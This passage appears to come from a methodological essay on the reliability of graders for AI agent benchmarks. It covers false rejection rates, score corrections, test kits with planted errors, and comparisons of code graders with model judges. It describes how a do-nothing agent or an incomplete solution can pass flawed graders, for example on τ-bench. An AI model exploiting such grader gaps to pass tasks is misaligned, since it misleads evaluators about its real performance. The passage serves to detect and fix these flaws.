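The 16 out of 18 result is somewhat biased in the validator's favor. One person decided the disputes, using the same replayed results that the validator relies on, and Gurram wrote the validator's rules while looking at parts of the same data. The check shows that the validator applied its standard correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the standard is right.

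Bad references affected measured accuracy more than any single grading rule Gurram tested. Gurram disabled or changed 20 rules one at a time, including one that treats different ways of writing a time as equal. No change moved average accuracy by more than 2.7 points. Grading against the benchmark's stored lists of calls, which contradict the request in 360 of 945 tasks, lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

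All this depends on simulated tools. The simulator reproduced all 10,396 stored results that Gurram replayed, but a live search engine may return different results later. The models' scores also depend on the harness, which didn't include descriptions of the arguments each tool expects. When Gurram added them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

### How small errors add up

A grader for the Orvane task could easily have eight checks: the six parts of the citation check, the comparison with 13.4998, and the rule against calls after the final answer. Suppose each wrongly rejects 2% of correct runs, independently of the others. The share of correct runs that pass all eight is

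0.98⁸ = 0.851

or about 85%. An agent that is always right would score 85%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score about 77%, even if the grader never accepted a wrong run. To keep the total below 5%, each check may reject at most 0.64% of correct runs.

Real checks are rarely independent. If all eight use the same faulty function to split the answer into sentences, they will fail the same runs and the total error rate will stay near 2%, but it reaches 16% if their errors never coincide. The actual rate is easy to measure by running the whole grader on correct runs and counting the failures.

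Adding checks reduces false acceptances only for mistakes that some check can detect. Several citation checks can detect a wrong filing identifier, but a search for the wrong subsidiary passes all eight checks if its figures happen to give 13.5%.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the average score. Let *p* be the true share of correct runs, *R* the false rejection rate and *A* the false acceptance rate. The grader's score *S* is then

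*S* = *p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)*A*

which gives

*p* = (*S* − *A*) / (1 − *R* − *A*)

If an agent scores 72% on a grader that rejects 15% of correct runs and accepts 2% of incorrect ones, its true success rate is about 84%. This correction applies to the average, not to single runs. It assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every agent, which is doubtful when agents format their answers differently, for example if only one ends them with a full stop.

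A single overall error rate isn't enough to correct a benchmark score, because the correction depends on whether the rate applies to the grader's passes and failures or to the correct and wrong answers it grades. In BIRD, a benchmark where models turn questions into database queries, 11.65% of a sample of reference queries were wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses that figure to adjust the top score from 74.9% to an interval around 69%, treating 11.65% of the passes and 11.65% of the failures as wrong. If the grader instead misjudges 11.65% of correct answers and 11.65% of wrong ones, the adjusted score would be 82.5%.

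False rejections also matter more as agents improve. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct runs and never accepts a wrong one. Grader errors then make up 7% of the recorded failures for an agent that is right in 60% of its runs, and 71% for one that is right in 98%. This is probably one reason people often find faults in old benchmarks, such as the rounding problem in CORE-Bench, when a strong model is released.

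### A test kit

The most useful tests of a grader use runs whose right verdict the developer already knows. For the Orvane grader, they could be:

| Test | Example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Known good run | the original log | pass |
| Agent that does nothing | no calls and an empty answer | fail |
| Planted error | the original log with 13.4%, or with [F-24] | fail |
| Equivalent rewrite | "Revenue grew by 13.5 per cent [F-25].", or one extra search | pass |
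| Broken log | the original log without the search result | no verdict |

A person should then read every case where the grader's verdict differs from the expected one, and a sample of real runs.

**Running a known good solution** tests the environment as well as the grader. When Zhang and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench's own reference solutions on 66 tasks, 22 failed the benchmark's tests, and 11 more gave no verdict or had an environment that wouldn't build. They attribute these failures to their own setup and excluded the tasks, which is the cautious choice. A known good solution can also pass for the wrong reason if the same program produced both the reference answer and the grading formula. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) therefore adds a test that solves each case by following the agent's instructions exactly, then measures the remaining error. This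 reveals tolerances that no solution following the instructions can meet.

The best-known result of this kind is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025 and applied it to ten benchmarks. They found faults in the tasks of seven, the grading of seven, and the reporting of all ten. In the first τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The correct end state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns nothing passes all of them. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. An agent could also pass a few other tasks by printing the whole database, because the grader only checked whether the answer contained a particular piece of text.

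Barres and colleagues say that many of the community fixes in τ³-bench came from outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and from contributors at Anthropic. The fixes correct wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the criteria. Princeton's leaderboard offers *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which omits the 24 tasks with known faults, such as an answer key that breaks the airline's policy or a date that has already passed.

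The do-nothing problem remains, however. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 146 airline and banking tasks and found that an agent that does nothing still got full marks on 23 of the airline tasks. The version they tested probably includes the fixes, because the banking tasks first appeared in τ³-bench.

As with questions that have no answer, a grader can fix this problem by requiring the agent to do a lookup and explicitly refuse. If that isn't practical, evaluators should follow the checklist and publish the do-nothing score next to the others, because a score of 60% is much less impressive if an agent that does nothing gets 38%.

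**Planted errors** should be small. Zhang and colleagues took the reference solution for each τ²-bench task and removed one step or changed one argument to a neighbouring value. The grader accepted at least one of these faulty solutions on 33 of the 146 tasks, and on those 33 it caught an average of 53% of the faulty solutions. They also removed one piece at a time from the reference solutions in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with carefully written tests. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete version still got full marks. Another benchmark's grader compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it accepted a solution that assigned them all to "unknown customer".

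Planting an error in the grader, such as by deleting one check, also helps developers find gaps in its tests. If no test result changes, either the check is redundant or the tests are missing a case.

**Equivalent rewrites** reveal false rejections. No run on the 146 τ²-bench tasks failed because of a harmless extra call, so that grader's errors are mainly false acceptances. Xin's rewrites check for false rejections of text answers, and Nusrat's answers just inside and outside the tolerance check for them in numerical answers.

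A grader that does well on planted faults may still make mistakes on real sessions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp wrote simple rules to detect faults in logs and tested them on 30 artificial logs containing 48 planted faults. The rules found all 48 and raised no false alarms. But on real sessions, the rule against too many tool calls flagged work that needed a lot of them.

### Reading the disputed runs

When a grader accepts a solution with a planted error, a person has to check it, because the solution may still be correct. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 solutions that Zhang and colleagues had cut short or altered. When they checked the 44, they found that 34 still met every requirement, often because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other ten, on six tasks, were false acceptances.

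People also tend to blame the agent first when a grader is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 faults in its own graders, all found while the test suite was being built. Of these, 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. The researchers had initially blamed the model for 27 of the 28.

For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, the task writers explained each failure and a second group checked their explanations. They found that nine of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures. Reviewing only failures can't find incorrect runs that passed, so evaluators should read some of the passes too. Even reading 50 passes without finding a mistake only shows that fewer than about 6% of passes are wrong.

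Human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 runs that annotators had labelled successful and disagreed with eight of those labels.

### Are model judges any better?

Vaghasiya and colleagues compared official verdicts with those of three experts on four benchmarks, two graded mainly by code and two by model judges:

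| Benchmark | Grader | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | database comparison and checks on the answer | 112 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | comparison of calls and simulated state | 200 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | model judge with reference claims | 89 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | model judge that writes its own criteria | 95 | 30.5% |

Together, the code graders were wrong on 16% of runs and the model judges on 22%. This doesn't show that code is better in general, because the tasks and some of the agents differ. The best model judge did better than the worst code grader.

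The errors differ in kind. BFCL's grader failed runs over punctuation and over differences in fields that had nothing to do with the task. A model judge can usually ignore such things, but it makes mistakes that code wouldn't. Zhang and colleagues tested the MCP-Atlas judge on 500 tasks with answers whose right verdict they knew:

| Test | Tasks where the judge erred |
|---|---|
| Same answer graded twice, with randomness turned off | 72 changed verdict |
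| Correct paraphrase of the reference | 47 rejected |
| Number 4% off, with a stated tolerance of 5% | 100 rejected |
| Number 6% off, with the same tolerance | 40 accepted |

A one-line Python comparison gets the last two right every time. The second row is more surprising, because model judges are supposed to be better than code at handling paraphrases.

Model judges also make scores less stable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that variation came from the agent, and the experiment can't separate it from the judge's. Adding judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading models together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

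Some work can't be graded by code alone. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had bankers judge 2,464 criteria for spreadsheets and presentations made by agents. About 37% of the criteria are about whether a figure is calculated correctly or matches its source, and code could check many of those. Others are about the layout of a slide or whether an argument fits the analysis. Two bankers judged each criterion and agreed on 92.1% of them, so expert judgments are also somewhat uncertain.

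False rejections and false acceptances have to be reported separately for model judges too. The agents in that study had met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right two thirds of the time and never find a fault.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also built a benchmark that grades with code wherever possible, as Anthropic recommends, and doesn't let the model judge overrule a failed check. Its grader agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs, and in the other 19 it rejected runs that the experts accepted. They wrote the tasks themselves, and the tasks are easier to check than most, so graders on other benchmarks may agree with experts less often.
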